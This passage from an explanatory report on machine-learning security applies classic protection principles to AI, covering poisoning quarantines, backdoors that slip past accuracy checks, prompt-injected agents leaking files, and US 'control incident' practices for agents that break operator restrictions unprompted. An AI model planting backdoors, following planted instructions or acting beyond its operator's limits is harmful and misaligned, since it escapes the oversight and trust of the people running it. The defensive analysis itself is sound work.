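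The word "appropriate" avoids writing a poorly chosen number into law, but it also lets providers choose an easy test. Technical standards are supposed to narrow that choice, and the Commission asked two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

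### Old design principles for new systems

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. In an October 2018 talk, Papernot examined what each one would mean for machine learning. The principles fit machine learning well, as three of them show.

Under the principle of **fail-safe defaults**, a system should refuse anything it has no positive reason to allow. Papernot suggested that a model could withhold low-confidence answers. This makes attacks harder, but he conceded that an attacker could adapt to the threshold. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, where the network gave most of its wrong answers with high confidence.

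For a model that keeps learning from new data, Papernot proposed a kind of quarantine:

1. Train a candidate model on the latest batch of data.
2. Compare it with the current model on a separate set of examples.
3. If performance has changed little, put the candidate into use. Otherwise discard both the candidate and the batch.

If the limit is half a percentage point, an attacker who wants to lower accuracy by ten points needs at least 20 batches. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older model as well would limit the total damage. Neither comparison would catch a good backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

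**Open design.** A defence should not depend on keeping its design secret (Kerckhoffs's principle). Papernot gave two reasons why hiding a model offers limited protection. An insider can leak it, or someone can recover it from a device that contains it. Even if the model stays hidden, an attacker can train a substitute. Defences that mask the gradient, including Papernot's own defensive distillation, have the same weakness. Differential privacy satisfies the principle because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

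Under the principle of **work factor**, designers should compare the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Papernot's example is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Making CAPTCHAs harder for machines achieves little if attackers can cheaply pay people to solve thousands of them. Lowd and Meek took the attacker's effort into account in 2005, but Papernot noted that most recent research no longer did, probably because altering a digital image takes almost no effort.

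How hard it is to defend a model also depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. A company may plant a secret trigger, called a watermark, in its own model so that it can recognise stolen copies. A watermark is technically much like a backdoor, but the company commits first and the thief can then try to remove the trigger. Papernot therefore expected removing backdoors to be easier than making watermarks that survive.

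These principles were written for systems with explicit rules, in which a user either has permission to open a file or doesn't. A model has no such rule for what counts as a cat or a harmful request. Papernot was still optimistic in a workshop panel recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*. He suggested that cryptography made progress once researchers had formally specified what attackers and defenders could do, and that machine learning might do the same because it is also largely mathematical. Differential privacy is the best evidence for this view. But nobody has a comparably precise definition of a harmful answer, or a way to prove that a language model will never follow a stranger's instructions.

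### What comes from ordinary security

Papernot also warned that a model can be no more secure than the computer that runs it. If the chip leaks the data it is processing, making the model robust won't keep that data private. Much of the protection companies now need has little to do with how a model learns.

Access control is the clearest case. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access is authorized. Progent, FIDES and CaMeL apply this principle to an agent's tool calls. At the same workshop, Phil Venables, then at Goldman Sachs, had asked how to limit the "blast radius" when an AI system goes wrong. In 2026 Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, similarly advised assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can reach and do.

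Software companies already protect their supply chains by keeping inventories of the components in their products and checking signatures on the files they download. EN 304 223 refers to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's work on such inventories. Inventories and signature checks also work for model weights, datasets and an agent's plug-ins, though they can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted.

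Logging matters because prevention will sometimes fail. Papernot called for records of improper access where a system can't block it, and for audits where nobody can give assurance in advance. A useful log for an AI agent includes the text it read as well as the actions it took. Otherwise, an investigator may see that the agent sent a file to a stranger but not which email contained the instruction.

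Disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw, usually before telling the public, to allow time for a fix. This worked for EchoLeak because Microsoft could change the software around the model. It works less well when the flaw is in what a model has learned. A programmer can often remove the exact error behind an ordinary bug, but a developer who retrains a model against one reported jailbreak can't be sure that a reworded version will fail.

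Incident response covers what an organisation does once something has gone wrong. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) divides them into five stages:

| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
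| Prepare | Installs technical controls and gets its staff ready |
| Detect | Watches for unexpected activity and secures the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Preserves evidence and shuts down the activity |
| Recover | Checks and strengthens containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Works with those affected, notifies the government and informs the public |

These practices build on NIST's existing guides for ordinary cybersecurity, but the incidents they address are unusual because they need no attacker. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's restrictions, although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. Adversarial machine learning offers little guidance on such incidents because it studies people who manipulate models. NIST's 2025 taxonomy explicitly excludes failures that occur without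 an adversary.

NIST is also revising its general guidance. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, after which NIST listed an update to its incident guide, SP 800-61, as future work. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, arranges its advice on AI under the headings of the Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already use for other systems.

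### Foundation, or one input among several?

NIST's taxonomy argues that learning from data exposes a system to attacks that traditional software doesn't face. A company that knew only ordinary security might protect its servers well and still train on a dataset that anyone could poison by buying expired web domains. NIST intends the taxonomy's terms to inform later standards and practice guides, and to some extent this has already happened. EN 304 223 cites the taxonomy, OWASP maps its risks to NIST's work and to ATLAS, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the field's terms.

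The opposing view is that AI security is mostly cybersecurity with a few extra attacks. ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and nearly all of its 13 principles could belong to a standard for any software if their titles didn't include the words "AI", "model" and "prompt". Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most organisations can manage these risks without robust models. Even NIST drew an ordinary security lesson from its guardrail theorem, that operators should keep monitoring and updating their systems.

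The second view describes the required work better. Of the five ordinary measures, only supply-chain checks need much knowledge of how training can go wrong, and the strongest protection for agents has come from restricting their actions. But counting principles understates what the research contributes, because a single finding can change how an organisation applies all the other principles. For example, no amount of testing has yet produced a model that reliably ignores planted instructions, so an agent's designers have to write its access rules as if an attacker might already control the model's next action.

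Papernot and colleagues took their main categories from computer security, and NIST later put those categories into its taxonomy. The taxonomy therefore gave security teams a familiar scheme with new attacks added, which may be one reason they could adopt it so readily.
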